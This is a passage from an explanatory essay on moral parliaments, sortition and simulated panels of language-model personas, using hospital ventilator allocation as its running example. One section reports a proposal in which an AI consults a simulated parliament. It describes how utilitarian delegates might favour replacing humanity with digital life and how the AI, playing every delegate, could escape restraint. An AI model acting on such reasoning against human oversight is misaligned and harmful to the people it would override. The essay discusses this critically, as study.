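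It is also hard to find out what anyone's credences are. A weather forecaster can compare many forecasts with the weather that followed, but no event will show whether Kantian ethics is correct. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built software for simulating a moral parliament. In its funding proposal on Manifund, it concedes that some users may not know how to specify their credences and suggests that a brief quiz might help.

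On a ten-seat panel, small errors in the credences can change which views get seats. If the designer gave natural law 4 per cent instead of 6 and virtue ethics 16 instead of 14, natural law would lose its only seat. Few people could say confidently which pair of figures better matched their own credences. The hospital should try several plausible sets of credences before relying on a close vote.

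Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also change with the circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a room containing scarce insulin that many diabetics may need or a room containing an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory. But it can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian judgment about the insulin is doubtful. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the utilitarian credence for the insulin room by 0.1, which lowers it to 0.06. Rescaled to add up to 1, the two credences are about 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient's room they remain 0.6 and 0.4.

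Szabo and Modgil prove that using different credences for different options can make the robot choose a room that every theory under consideration ranks lower. In a variant of the case, the left and right rooms score 1 and 0 under one theory, and 4 and 3 under another. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, its weighted score is 2.2. With 0.13 and 0.87 for the right room, its score is 2.61, so the robot chooses the right room.

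They defend this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions at Berkeley, women had the higher admission rate in each department but the lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't give the robot a reason to overrule a unanimous verdict. A hospital would struggle to justify announcing policy B after every panelist preferred policy A.

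The utilitarian persona should account for doubtful predictions in its own argument, which is simpler than reducing its seats. A competent utilitarian already gives less weight to a benefit that may never arrive, so reducing the seats as well would count the same doubt twice. Adjusting credences for each dilemma would also give the designer an easy way to influence the result.

### High stakes and low credence

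Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory can gain influence if it implies that an enormous amount is at stake. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even a tiny insect by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who thought this theory extremely unlikely might still have to arrange their life around it, a problem philosophers call *fanaticism*.

In a parliament of 100 delegates, a theory with 1 per cent credence gets one delegate, however much it implies is at stake. That delegate can still trade votes to gain influence on the questions that matter most to it. The hospital's natural-law delegate, for example, could offer the utilitarians its vote on ventilators in return for their support on a question about ending life. A high-stakes view can therefore gain influence on some questions only by giving up influence on others. This limit seems fair, though trading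 does little for a view on which every question is a potential catastrophe.

Not everyone agrees that fanaticism is a mistake. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe someone who is almost certain of consequentialism but still refuses to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because there is a small chance that the killing would be gravely wrong. Many people would approve of this caution, which relies on the same reasoning as fanaticism.

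The parliament has its own defect, because its preferences can form a cycle. This can happen, for example, when three theories with equal credence rank three ventilator policies.

| Policy | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance of survival | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Lottery among patients | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| First come, first served | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer survival to the lottery, two thirds prefer the lottery to first-come-first-served, and two thirds prefer first-come-first-served to survival. If the hospital puts the policies to a vote two at a time, the order of the votes determines the winner. Decision theorists call such preferences *intransitive*. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical problem.

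A parliament that takes decisions one at a time may also make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. A theory's delegates may win a vote that matters little to it and lose one that matters a great deal, with no chance to trade one for the other. Deciding everything in one session would solve this, but nobody can plan a whole life, or a hospital's entire future, all at once.

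Newberry and Ord reply that anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism must almost certainly accept some flaw of this kind. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty about facts is reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless approach lets tiny chances of huge payoffs dominate. A timid one rules out even a very small drop in the chance of success, however large the resulting increase in the payoff. If the result also holds for moral uncertainty, intransitivity alone isn't a decisive reason to reject the parliament, because each alternative has a serious flaw too.

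### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt model the theories as bargainers, without delegates or votes, using a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash.

1. Choose a *disagreement point*, which is how well each theory does if the bargainers fail to agree.
2. For each option, work out how much each theory gains compared with that point.
3. Raise each theory's gain to the power of your credence in it, and multiply the results. The option with the highest product wins.

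With two theories, the product is (gain₁)^(credence₁) × (gain₂)^(credence₂). An option that leaves either theory with no gain has a product of zero, so the formula tends to favour compromises. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten doesn't change the winner, so the theories need no common scale. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the winner either.

In their example, Jenny gives equal credence to utilitarianism and a common-sense view. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction or on supporting homeless people. The spending decision matters more under utilitarianism, and the decision about killing matters more under the common-sense view. The disagreement point here gives each theory its worst score, −10.

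| Package | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score | Gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 | 20 and 0 | 0 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 | 19 and 19 | 19 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 | 0 and 20 | 0 |

The second package wins easily, because it includes each theory's preferred option in the decision where that theory has more at stake. But if Jenny takes the decisions separately, under the formula she should toss a coin for each one. Each theory's average score over the four equally likely results is then 0 instead of 9. The verdict therefore depends on how many decisions Jenny considers together, and any grouping smaller than her whole life seems arbitrary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds*. Expected choiceworthiness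 doesn't have this problem as long as the two decisions are separate according to both theories.

Another difficulty is that the bargaining is imaginary, so the philosopher has to choose the disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail. It could be the worst score for each theory, a lottery over the theories' favourite options, or the result of doing nothing. The choice matters because a theory that would lose a lot without a deal has a weak bargaining position. If a highly probable theory would lose a lot and an improbable one hardly anything, the deal can favour the improbable theory, so the method is not entirely immune to fanaticism.

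In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged their method inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, they judged the method neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a market in which each theory owns a share of your resources equal to your credence in it. Theories trade only when both gain, and otherwise each spends its own share. Suppose you are giving away your savings and are torn between total utilitarianism, which favors creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. Without a trade, the first would fund fertility treatment and the second contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both consider malaria nets better than nothing, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

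They answer the problem of small worlds by saying that your options are the plans you can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider four packages, so she should take both decisions together. Nobody can settle a plan for the rest of their life, so that isn't an option. This answer is sensible for one person, but on a hospital panel the designer sets the agenda, and could stop a minority view from trading by scheduling its most important question separately.

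The hospital could use the market most easily when it has something to divide. It could let utilitarians set the rule for 40 per cent of the ventilators and Kantians for 30 per cent, so that some went to the patients with the best chances and others were allocated by lottery. It can't divide a yes-or-no decision about lying in this way.

### Parliaments in software

Rethink Priorities built its Moral Parliament Tool to help donors divide money among charitable projects. The delegates are sets of numbers, not language models, and they don't debate. The researchers describe each worldview by the importance it gives to different beneficiaries, present versus future people, creating good versus preventing harm, kinds of value such as pleasure or justice, and risk. They describe 19 hypothetical projects in similar terms, and the software calculates how valuable each project is under each worldview.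 A user who is equally confident in Kantianism and common sense could give each ten delegates, then choose how the parliament reaches a decision.

To model effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, the team began with a 2019 survey. About 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12 per cent with other forms of consequentialism, 8 per cent with virtue ethics and 3.5 per cent with deontology. The researchers gave two thirds of the seats to various utilitarian worldviews and many of the remaining seats to egalitarianism, to represent people who focus on animals. The survey answers did not translate directly into the tool's worldviews, so this took some judgment. The seats were based on population shares rather than anyone's credences.

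With the same delegates, different methods gave very different results. My Favourite Theory strongly favoured reducing global catastrophic risks, while expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Nash bargaining and the moral marketplace spread the money most widely. The choice of method may therefore matter as much as the number of seats each view gets.

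The tool probably represents some views better than others. It models a Kantian as someone who gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, cares only about justice and equity, and is highly averse to risk. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that deontologists may care more about what is permissible than about how much value a project produces, and might behave differently in a parliament. A language model playing a Kantian could at least classify a proposal as forbidden instead of giving it a low score.

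Rethink Priorities later adapted the tool to bioethics. *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* (Clatterbuck 2025) describes six worldviews that the team considered common in the field. One calls for transforming health systems for future generations, and another for putting people in immediate danger first. The others are utilitarianism, libertarianism, a capabilities view (everyone should have the freedom and resources to flourish), and a view focused on making up for past injustices. None is religious. The team invented the participants and, in the main examples, represented each worldview equally, so this moral parliament did not use credences.

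One of its tasks was to divide a grant for fighting COVID-19 among five projects. Expected choiceworthiness gave slightly more than half the money to vaccine projects. A rule that protects the least satisfied worldview moved money towards antiviral drugs for severe cases. Adding utilitarians and supporters of system-wide change increased the share for vaccines, though Clatterbuck says changes in membership may have smaller effects than people expect.

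The worldviews are general, so the team could reuse them for maternal care and global health. Clatterbuck and colleagues would have the public supply the values and have experts judge which projects serve those values. This division would suit the hospital too, since a patient can have a firm view about fairness without knowing how well a ventilator works. But the experts would still have to judge what each worldview implies for a project, and that isn't purely a medical question.

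The most ambitious proposal is for an AI system to consult a simulated parliament before it acts. The example in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives utilitarianism 40 per cent of the delegates, and Kantianism and virtue ethics 30 per cent each. The utilitarians might want to replace humanity with digital life, and the Kantians would refuse. But the Kantians in the example care only that nobody kills humans, and don't require that humans live well. The two groups could therefore agree that humans will survive and that the AI will make their lives as good as possible, which is better for humans than either theory alone.

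The paper presents this as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophe, not as a guarantee against it. Delegates are supposed to reflect how likely "we" think each theory is, but the paper doesn't specify whose credences would guide a powerful machine. The AI would also play every delegate, so how well the Kantians could restrain it would depend on how well it represented their views. If the utilitarian share rose above half and decisions took only a simple majority, the utilitarians would no longer need to bargain with the other delegates.

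## Drawing people by lot instead of listing views

Most of the seat rules so far start from a list of views, so whoever writes the list can bias the result before anyone counts believers or estimates credences. *Sortition*, or choosing members by lot, needs no list. The hospital would draw ten patients at random, and each would bring their own moral outlook, even if no philosopher has named it.

Organisers already use lotteries to fill *mini-publics*, small groups of citizens who study an issue and make recommendations. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 40 organisations running these assemblies in over 25 countries. Two assemblies commissioned by the Irish parliament led to same-sex marriage and abortion being legalised.

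The main argument for a lottery is that it gives everyone the same chance of a seat, whatever they believe and however well they argue. A lottery is also hard to rig. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that an unpredictable draw makes it harder to bribe the members, and that organisers who pick at random among equally acceptable panels can't favour their friends.

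Drawing people by lot also spares a hospital from having to publish an official list of moral positions or tell anyone that their view isn't on it. The splitting problem disappears too, because each utilitarian is entered in the draw once, whether the designer recognises one kind of utilitarianism or three.

### From invitation to panel

In a real assembly, organisers can't draw the members straight from the population, because most people say no. They usually work in four steps.

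1. They send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people or households.
2. People who are willing to take part reply and answer some questions about themselves. These volunteers are the *pool*.
3. The organisers set *quotas*, each of which is a lower and an upper limit on how many panel members may have a given characteristic. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.
4. A program called a *selection algorithm* draws a panel from the pool that meets every quota.

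Where there is no population register, the draw is unequal from the start because organisers use postal lists. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) note in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* that these under-represent rural areas and households that don't speak English, among others. Only about 5 per cent of those invited accept, according to Kyle Redman, who runs such events, in Redman, Spada and Peixoto's *How representative is it really?* Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) say in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* that the volunteers differ from everyone else in ideology as well as in age and education. Quotas can correct the differences that organisers ask about, but can't be relied on to correct others.

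Some members then fail to turn up, so organisers often keep alternates on standby. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) looked at 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities and people with the least education.

### Why the chances can't be equal

Quotas can make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of being chosen. Suppose four women and three men volunteer for a panel of two, and the quotas require one woman and one man, and also one young person and one old person. Equal chances would be two in seven, or 29 per cent each. But the women share one seat, so their chances average 25 per cent, and the men share the other, so theirs average 33 per cent.

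Only two kinds of panel meet the quotas. One has a young woman and an old man, and the other has the old woman and the young man. The table shows each volunteer's chance of being picked under two ways of drawing the panel.

| Volunteers | Number | Lowest chance made as high as possible | Every valid panel equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 3 | 25% | 29% |
| Old woman | 1 | 25% | 14% |
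| Young man | 1 | 25% | 14% |
| Old men | 2 | 37.5% | 43% |

The first method, which Flanigan and colleagues put into practice under the name LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. Here the lowest chance can't exceed 25 per cent, because four women share a seat.

Older algorithms filled the panel one person at a time, each time picking at random among people whose selection seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected, and some had almost none. LEXIMIN first calculates a set of valid panels, with a probability for each, then draws one of them. A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, but a fairly small set is always enough to reach the fairest possible chances. The algorithm keeps adding panels to the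 set until no further panel would make the chances fairer.

One organisation had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4 per cent. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent. Across ten real pools, the lowest chance LEXIMIN gave anyone was between 26 and 65 per cent of an equal chance. These figures cover only volunteers, because someone who never got a letter, or threw it away, has no chance under any algorithm.

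The second method in the table is the *maximum-entropy* selection that de Azevedo and Gölz propose. Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is, and the most unpredictable draw makes every valid panel equally likely. In the example, the old woman and the young man appear on only one of the seven valid panels, so they are less likely to be chosen than under LEXIMIN. On real data too, the lowest chance anyone had of being chosen was smaller, averaging 3.4 per cent against 8 per cent for LEXIMIN.

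In return, the method is much easier to explain. It gives the same result as pulling names out of a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again until a panel meets them. Doing this literally would take far too long, so the algorithm counts the ways of completing a valid panel and uses the counts to guide the draw. The algorithm drew a panel in 78 of 86 real cases.

De Azevedo and Gölz's method is also harder to cheat. Volunteers describe themselves, and under LEXIMIN, those who misreport their characteristics can push their chance of selection close to certainty as the pool grows. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, their method keeps such gains as small as possible.

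LEXIMIN draws from a small set of panels, which may all happen to be unrepresentative in the same way on a characteristic that has no quota. To test this, the researchers removed one category of quota, such as age, and checked how often the selected panel would have met it anyway. In many cases LEXIMIN's panels had no chance of meeting it, and maximum-entropy panels met it more often. Moral views usually have no quota, so this is some reason to prefer maximum entropy, the newer method, although the test covered only characteristics that organisers had thought to record.

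An organiser who wants both can give each volunteer the same chance of selection as under LEXIMIN and make the draw as random as possible in every other respect. This version worked on fewer pools (48 of the 86), but where the researchers could compare the two, its panels were almost as varied as those of the pure method.

### Two assemblies

In 2019, six committees of the British House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to consider how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The organisers sent 30,000 letters, four fifths to addresses drawn from the whole country and the rest to the most deprived areas, where they expected fewer people to reply. They got 1,748 positive responses, or 5.8 per cent. A computer then selected 110 people, and 108 attended.

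The quotas covered age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, and whether people lived in a town or the country. They also covered one attitude, how concerned people were about climate change. Without that quota, the assembly might have filled up with people who were already worried, since they have the most reason to volunteer. The table uses figures from Climate Assembly UK's report to compare the actual membership with the numbers that would have matched a national poll.

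| Concern about climate change | Actual members | Members in proportion to the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 53 | 56 |
| Fairly concerned | 35 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 16 | 10 |
| Not at all concerned | 3 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The organisers deliberately gave the two less concerned groups about three extra places combined. Only the milder group gained, and people who were not concerned at all still ended up two members short. A quota protects only the category it is written for, so combining a small group with a larger, similar one can leave the small group short even when the organisers are trying to help.

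Australia went much further in 2001, at a three-day Deliberative Poll on reconciliation between Indigenous and other Australians. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, the organisers deliberately over-represented Indigenous people, who made up 46 of the 390 participants. A proportional share would have been about ten, since Indigenous people were about 2.5 per cent of the population.

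The organisers put all 46 Indigenous participants into ten of the 25 discussion groups, leaving the other fifteen with none. With proportional numbers, they could still have had ten mixed groups, but each would have had one Indigenous member instead of four or five. If Mansbridge is right about critical mass, that is a large difference.

The arrangement also made the event an experiment, because the organisers assigned the other participants to mixed or unmixed groups at random. *Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts* (Kim, Fishkin and Luskin, 2018) combined the results with those of a similar poll in Bulgaria about the Roma. Participants with a minority member in their small group became more supportive of policies to help that minority. They also changed their view of how much society disadvantaged the minority, though they had learned no more facts about it than other participants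 had.

Critics of the Australian design replied that the groups without Indigenous members had also become more supportive of reconciliation, so the organisers had given up proportional representation for nothing. The experiment partly answers this, since contact had an effect beyond that of the rest of the weekend. But it measured support for particular policies, and someone who opposes those policies would not see the added support as an improvement. The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* defends over-representation on other grounds, arguing that groups seldom heard elsewhere should get as many opportunities to be heard as possible, even if university-educated, middle-aged men get fewer places than their share of the population would give them.

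### The views a lottery misses

A fair draw can easily leave out a small group. If a share *p* of the population holds a view, each random draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* members of a panel lack the view is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Since 4 per cent of the hospital's population holds care ethics, the chance that a ten-member panel includes none of them is 0.96^10, or about 66 per cent.

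| Share of the population | Chance of absence, 10 seats | Chance of absence, 100 seats | Seats for a 95% chance of inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (natural law) | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | 5 |
| 12% (virtue ethics) | 28% | Under 0.1% | 24 |
| 4% (care ethics) | 66% | 1.7% | 74 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 299 |

A random panel of ten would include all five of the hospital's views only about 16 per cent of the time. This is a poor result for a method whose appeal is that selecting people also brings in their views. The result is worse if people who hold a particular view are reluctant to volunteer. If care ethicists replied to invitations half as often as everyone else, a panel of 100 would include no care ethicists about 13 per cent of the time, unless a quota happened to correct for it.

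Even the right participants may not raise all the right arguments. *What Would Dahl Say?* raises the question of how the organisers of a Deliberative Poll could be sure that participants voiced every relevant discourse, given that discourses don't belong to particular people. For example, a patient who sometimes thinks like a care ethicist may spend the whole weekend talking about costs.

Practitioners disagree about how much small samples matter. Paolo Spada and Tiago Peixoto argue that quotas can't justify treating 70 people or fewer as a representative sample. Redman replies that many assemblies require 80 per cent support for any recommendation, which makes a chance majority less likely to decide the outcome. Spada and Peixoto answer that the mix of members also affects how opinions change during the discussion, so one would have to repeat the assembly with many different samples and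 average the results. This would be prohibitively expensive with real citizens but is cheap with language models, which is probably the best reason to try sortition in software.

The simplest remedy for missed views is a larger assembly, but 100 people can't hold a conversation. If they shared an hour equally, each would speak for 36 seconds, compared with six minutes at tables of ten. Large assemblies therefore split into smaller groups. The British climate assembly divided into three groups by topic, with about 36 members each, and much of the discussion took place at smaller tables. The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly* reports that 106 members similarly split into three topic streams for three of their seven weekends.

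Splitting an assembly into groups undoes some of the gain in coverage. If an assembly of 100 has four care ethicists and sits at ten tables, at least six tables have none, and the people there will hear the view only if somebody reports it to the whole assembly. The British assembly's topic groups each made their own recommendations. Only three members were not at all concerned about climate change, so an even split would have put one in each group.

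Organisers can reduce the effect by moving people between tables. The British assembly used seating plans that mixed members on all seven criteria, and changed the plans every day while it met in person. A simulated assembly could do the same, or it could keep members at their tables and pass each table's arguments to the next.

### Quotas on moral attitudes

If age and region don't guarantee a range of moral views, organisers can set a quota on the moral attitude itself. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics did nearly this for an English jury on assisted dying in 2024. It first surveyed 2,000 people, according to its recruitment summary, *Citizens' Jury*. About 69 per cent agreed that assisted dying should be legal, and 15 per cent disagreed. The council used these figures as targets for the jury, with minimum numbers so that minority views would not be under-represented. Six of the 34 people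 recruited were opposed, and five of those six were among the 28 who stayed to the end.

The jury backed a change in the law, and opponents objected to its make-up. FATE's *Assisted dying law change backed by ‘citizens’ jury’* reports the complaint that most of those recruited were already in favour. According to Dignity in Dying's *Assisted dying a movement whose time has come*, 17 of the 28 jurors supported legalisation at the start and 20 at the end. Dignity in Dying campaigns for legalisation, but its starting figure matches the council's own. The jury therefore began with 61 per cent in favour, a smaller majority than among the public.

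The opponents in effect wanted equal seats for each side, which would have tested the arguments better but represented the public less accurately. People who use sortition still have to choose between these goals once they set a quota for views on the question the panel will vote on.

Filling quotas by attitude also requires a list of views, though a shorter one, because someone has to write the survey question and decide which answers count as different. A question about one policy is easier to agree on than a catalogue of ethical theories, but it records people's positions and not their reasons. One juror may oppose assisted dying because God forbids killing, and another because disabled patients might feel pressure to die. If a quota provides three strong opponents, all three could have the same reason. People can also lie about their attitudes more safely than about their age. A supporter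 of assisted dying could pose as an opponent to get one of the scarcer places, and nobody could prove otherwise.

The hospital could guarantee a view only a minimum number of places. If eight of its 200 volunteers are care ethicists, it could reserve one of the ten places for them and draw the other nine from everyone else. Each care ethicist would then have a 12.5 per cent chance of selection, and each of the others would have a 4.7 per cent chance. Care ethics would be certain to be present, but the hospital would have to defend a visible departure from equal chances. Spada and Peixoto think organisers should always have to defend their sampling strategy, because it is a political decision that no statistical formula can make neutral. Democracy Technologies makes the same point about ordinary demographic quotas. Organisers who balance a panel by income but not by chronic illness have already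 decided which groups its members represent, and the members may not see themselves as representing those groups at all.

### From people to personas

The easiest way to imitate a lottery in software is to draw records from a census and turn each into a persona, such as a 58-year-old woman in Leeds who left school at sixteen. Nobody declines the invitation or drops out, so every record could have exactly the same chance of selection, which no real assembly can offer. A panel of 74 takes little more work to organise than a panel of ten.

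But the argument for sortition was that each person brings their own view, and a census record doesn't contain one. The model has to infer what a woman of that age in that city would think about ventilators. Real women who fit the description will disagree, whereas personas built from the same record will tend to give the same answer. Knowing her religion would help less than one might expect, because American Catholics divide fairly evenly on whether right and wrong depend on the situation. The hospital would have replaced the designer's list of views with the base model's stereotypes, which are harder to inspect. Richer records might not solve the problem either. Jang and colleagues built agents from real people's survey answers, and the agents mostly failed to match those people's opinions.

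A better imitation would draw real patients by lot and interview them, then build an agent from each interview. Low and colleagues' platform, Habermolt, shows how building agents from interviews might work, though its users signed up rather than being drawn by lot. By May 2026 it had 159 agents and 140 deliberations. An agent can join a debate by itself, using what it has stored about its user from earlier conversations, or the user can send it to a particular debate after an interview on that topic.

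Opinions within each debate were less alike after a topic interview, with an average similarity score of 0.649, compared with 0.745 when agents wrote by themselves. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity is probably not specific to one model. Longer stored profiles didn't help. If anything, agents with longer profiles wrote slightly more typical opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, too few to be confident about the size of the gap, but the hospital would be wise to ask its patients about ventilators instead of relying on a general profile.

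Interviews also partly solve a problem of authority. Brown (2006), in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation*, distinguishes five things people may mean by representation: authorisation, accountability, expertise, participation and resemblance. A lottery mainly supplies resemblance. Brown says that citizens might agree to have their governors chosen by lot, but the draw itself expresses nobody's consent. In Brown's account, panel members have only "lay authority", which allows them to contribute their own experience, insight or emotion but not to act on other people's behalf.

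A census persona has no experience to contribute, so if it tells the panel about nursing a dying husband, the model made the story up. The Australian organisers credited much of their participants' change of mind to first-hand accounts of disadvantage. An invented account might sway a panel just as much, which is a reason to forbid personas from giving one. A persona also can't refuse to serve or be embarrassed afterwards by what it said. As with a Kantian persona, nobody has the standing to withdraw it if it argues badly.

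When an agent is built from an interview, the patient can agree to take part, read what the agent said, and correct or withdraw it. Habermolt sends each user a weekly email about the recent action by their agent that is most likely to have misrepresented them, because few people would check without a reminder. This gives the patient control over their own agent but gives other patients none, and a Catholic who was not drawn still has no way to hold accountable the Catholic who was.

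Moving the lottery into software also weakens its protection against rigging. A designer who dislikes the first panel can draw another, and the published transcript won't show it. Organisers of real assemblies can guard against this with the public draws De Azevedo and Gölz describe, in which they first produce a list of, say, 1,000 valid panels and then pick one with a lottery machine in front of witnesses. The hospital could do the same with its patients' agents, provided it published the list before the draw and ran the debate with whichever panel was drawn.

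## Whether seats change what the panel concludes

If every panel drifts to the answer its base model tends to give, the hospital would get the same ventilator policy whichever seat rule it used. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed, and most of it comes from agents that had no assigned moral theory.

### Two panels, one winning policy

Zohny's two debates come closest to a direct test. In the scenario, a group of English hospitals has 32 ventilators and expects 58 patients to need one within 72 hours. The panel had to choose one of four policies:

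- *Dynamic prognosis.* The patients most likely to survive get the ventilators. Every 48 hours a committee reassesses them, and it may move a ventilator from a patient who has got worse to someone else.
- *Weighted lottery.* The ranking is the same, but a lottery settles any tie for the last ventilator. People from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.
- *One-shot allocation.* The ranking is the same, and nobody loses a ventilator for another patient's benefit.
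- *Essential workers.* This works like dynamic prognosis, with a bonus point for essential workers.

Four personas sat on both panels. For the second debate, Zohny replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal adviser.

| Policy | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic prognosis | 2 (nurse, consequentialist) | 0 |
| Weighted lottery | 4 (disability-rights advocate, Catholic, virtue ethicist, care ethicist) | 4 (disability-rights advocate, legal adviser, nurse, consequentialist) |
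| One-shot allocation | 0 | 2 (Kantian, virtue ethicist) |
| Essential workers | 0 | 0 |

The lottery won four to two both times, with a different set of supporters. According to Zohny's abstract, four continuing personas changed position, but the votes show three. The disability-rights advocate chose the lottery in both debates.

Despite the identical scores, opinion shifted on the main question, whether to take a ventilator from one patient to save another. The lottery policy's text doesn't mention such withdrawals, but the personas assumed it ruled them out. On that reading, the first panel opposed withdrawals by four to two, and the second unanimously.

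The consequentialist's change of mind is the most striking. In the first debate it estimated that dynamic prognosis would save six to nine more patients than a fixed allocation. In the second it also counted lost public trust, lawsuits and trauma among staff, and decided that these outweighed a small loss of life. Zohny thinks the legal adviser probably influenced both the consequentialist and the nurse by arguing that English law doesn't support withdrawal for another patient's benefit. But Zohny calls the new reasoning "adaptively convenient", because the consequentialist never explained where its new figures came from.

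The design can't show that the new members caused these changes, because each panel debated only once and language models often change their answers without any new influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions and then asked them to reconsider. On questions where the copies had disagreed, they changed 37 per cent of their answers without seeing any other copy's answers. If each of Zohny's four continuing personas had an independent 37 per cent chance of voting differently in a rerun, at least three would do so in about 15 per cent of reruns. The true rate for these personas could be much lower or higher. Rerunning the first panel a few dozen times would have measured it.

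The two debates also cover only two of the 28 six-member panels that the eight personas could form. The other 26 might not have produced a different winner. Suppose the personas in both debates always voted as they did in the first, and the others voted as they did in their only debate. The lottery would then have five supporters, dynamic prognosis two and one-shot allocation one. Any panel of six would include at least three supporters of the lottery and at most two of any other policy, so the lottery would win all 28 debates.

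The repeated result is therefore weak evidence that membership doesn't matter, and also weak evidence for Zohny's other explanation, that the base model leans towards options that look fair and uncontroversial. No persona had more than one seat, so the debates tested which views take part, not how many seats each should have.

### Debates that end in the same place

Jang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on starting numbers, using simulated citizens instead of moral theorists. Besides running the nuclear-power simulation, they built 640 personas from profiles of South Koreans and used the same six language models to ask them eight policy questions about the environment and the low birth rate.

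The personas represented the public poorly even before they debated. In the main model, the share of personas choosing a given position differed from the share in national surveys by an average of 31 percentage points. Jang and colleagues also made 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as men and women, to see which group favoured a position more. The personas got the direction right in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10.

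The researchers then put the personas in rooms of six for three rounds of debate and asked each one privately for its position after each round. Some rooms started unanimous on one side, some unanimous on the other, and some evenly split. In the main model, all three kinds of room ended with similar positions on six of the seven questions where they could be compared. Some unanimous rooms finished with a majority for the side nobody had supported at the start. If a panel of moral views behaved like this, giving utilitarians eight seats instead of two would make little difference to its conclusions.

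Most of the movement in the agents' views happened without any influence from the other speakers. In a *sealed monologue*, each agent speaks for three rounds but sees only its own earlier speeches. When the researchers ran the same rooms as sealed monologues, the rooms ended in nearly the same place. On whether to put environmental protection before economic growth, an average of 5.7 of the six agents chose the environment after both debates and monologues. The largest difference was on the one question that had divided the personas fairly evenly, whether to solve environmental problems by stricter enforcement or voluntary effort. An average of 2.5 agents favoured enforcement after debates and 1.95 after monologues.

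Jang and colleagues' agents did not simply return to the base model's own opinion, unlike the simulated partisans in earlier work they cite. Without a persona, the main model almost always said that climate policy should put renewable energy before protection against floods and heat. With a persona, it chose protection 97 per cent of the time, and the balanced rooms ended almost unanimously for protection. The persona descriptions changed where the debates ended up, although the number of agents starting on each side hardly did. A designer may therefore have more influence through the wording of the personas than through the number of seats.

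Starting numbers mattered more in some other models. When rooms of GPT-6-luna agents chose which climate technology to support, those that began unanimous for renewable energy stayed unanimous. Rooms that began evenly split ended with an average of 4.2 supporters of renewable energy, and rooms that began unanimous for recycling ended with an average of 2.3.

Agents changed sides far less often when the prompt reminded them of their position. In the main model, 48 per cent changed sides when the prompt didn't mention their earlier answer, but none did when one line of the first-round prompt stated which side they supported. In the other five models, the same line reduced the share who changed sides from 40–49 per cent to 1–15 per cent. Much of the effect seems to come from agents rereading their own speeches. In a separate run, agents argued an assigned side and none changed sides, but 47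 per cent did when the researchers hid the agents' own speeches from them before asking for their positions.

The main reason to doubt that the results carry over to moral theories is that the citizen personas had little to tie them to a position. They had an age, a job, a region and a short life story, which rarely settle a question about housing loans. A Kantian persona is given a principle and a list of forbidden moves every time it speaks, so it is more like an agent reminded of its side. The number of agents starting on each side should then matter more. But a persona can still apply the same principle in different ways. Zohny's virtue ethicist gave virtue-based reasons for the lottery in one debate and for one-shot allocation in the other.

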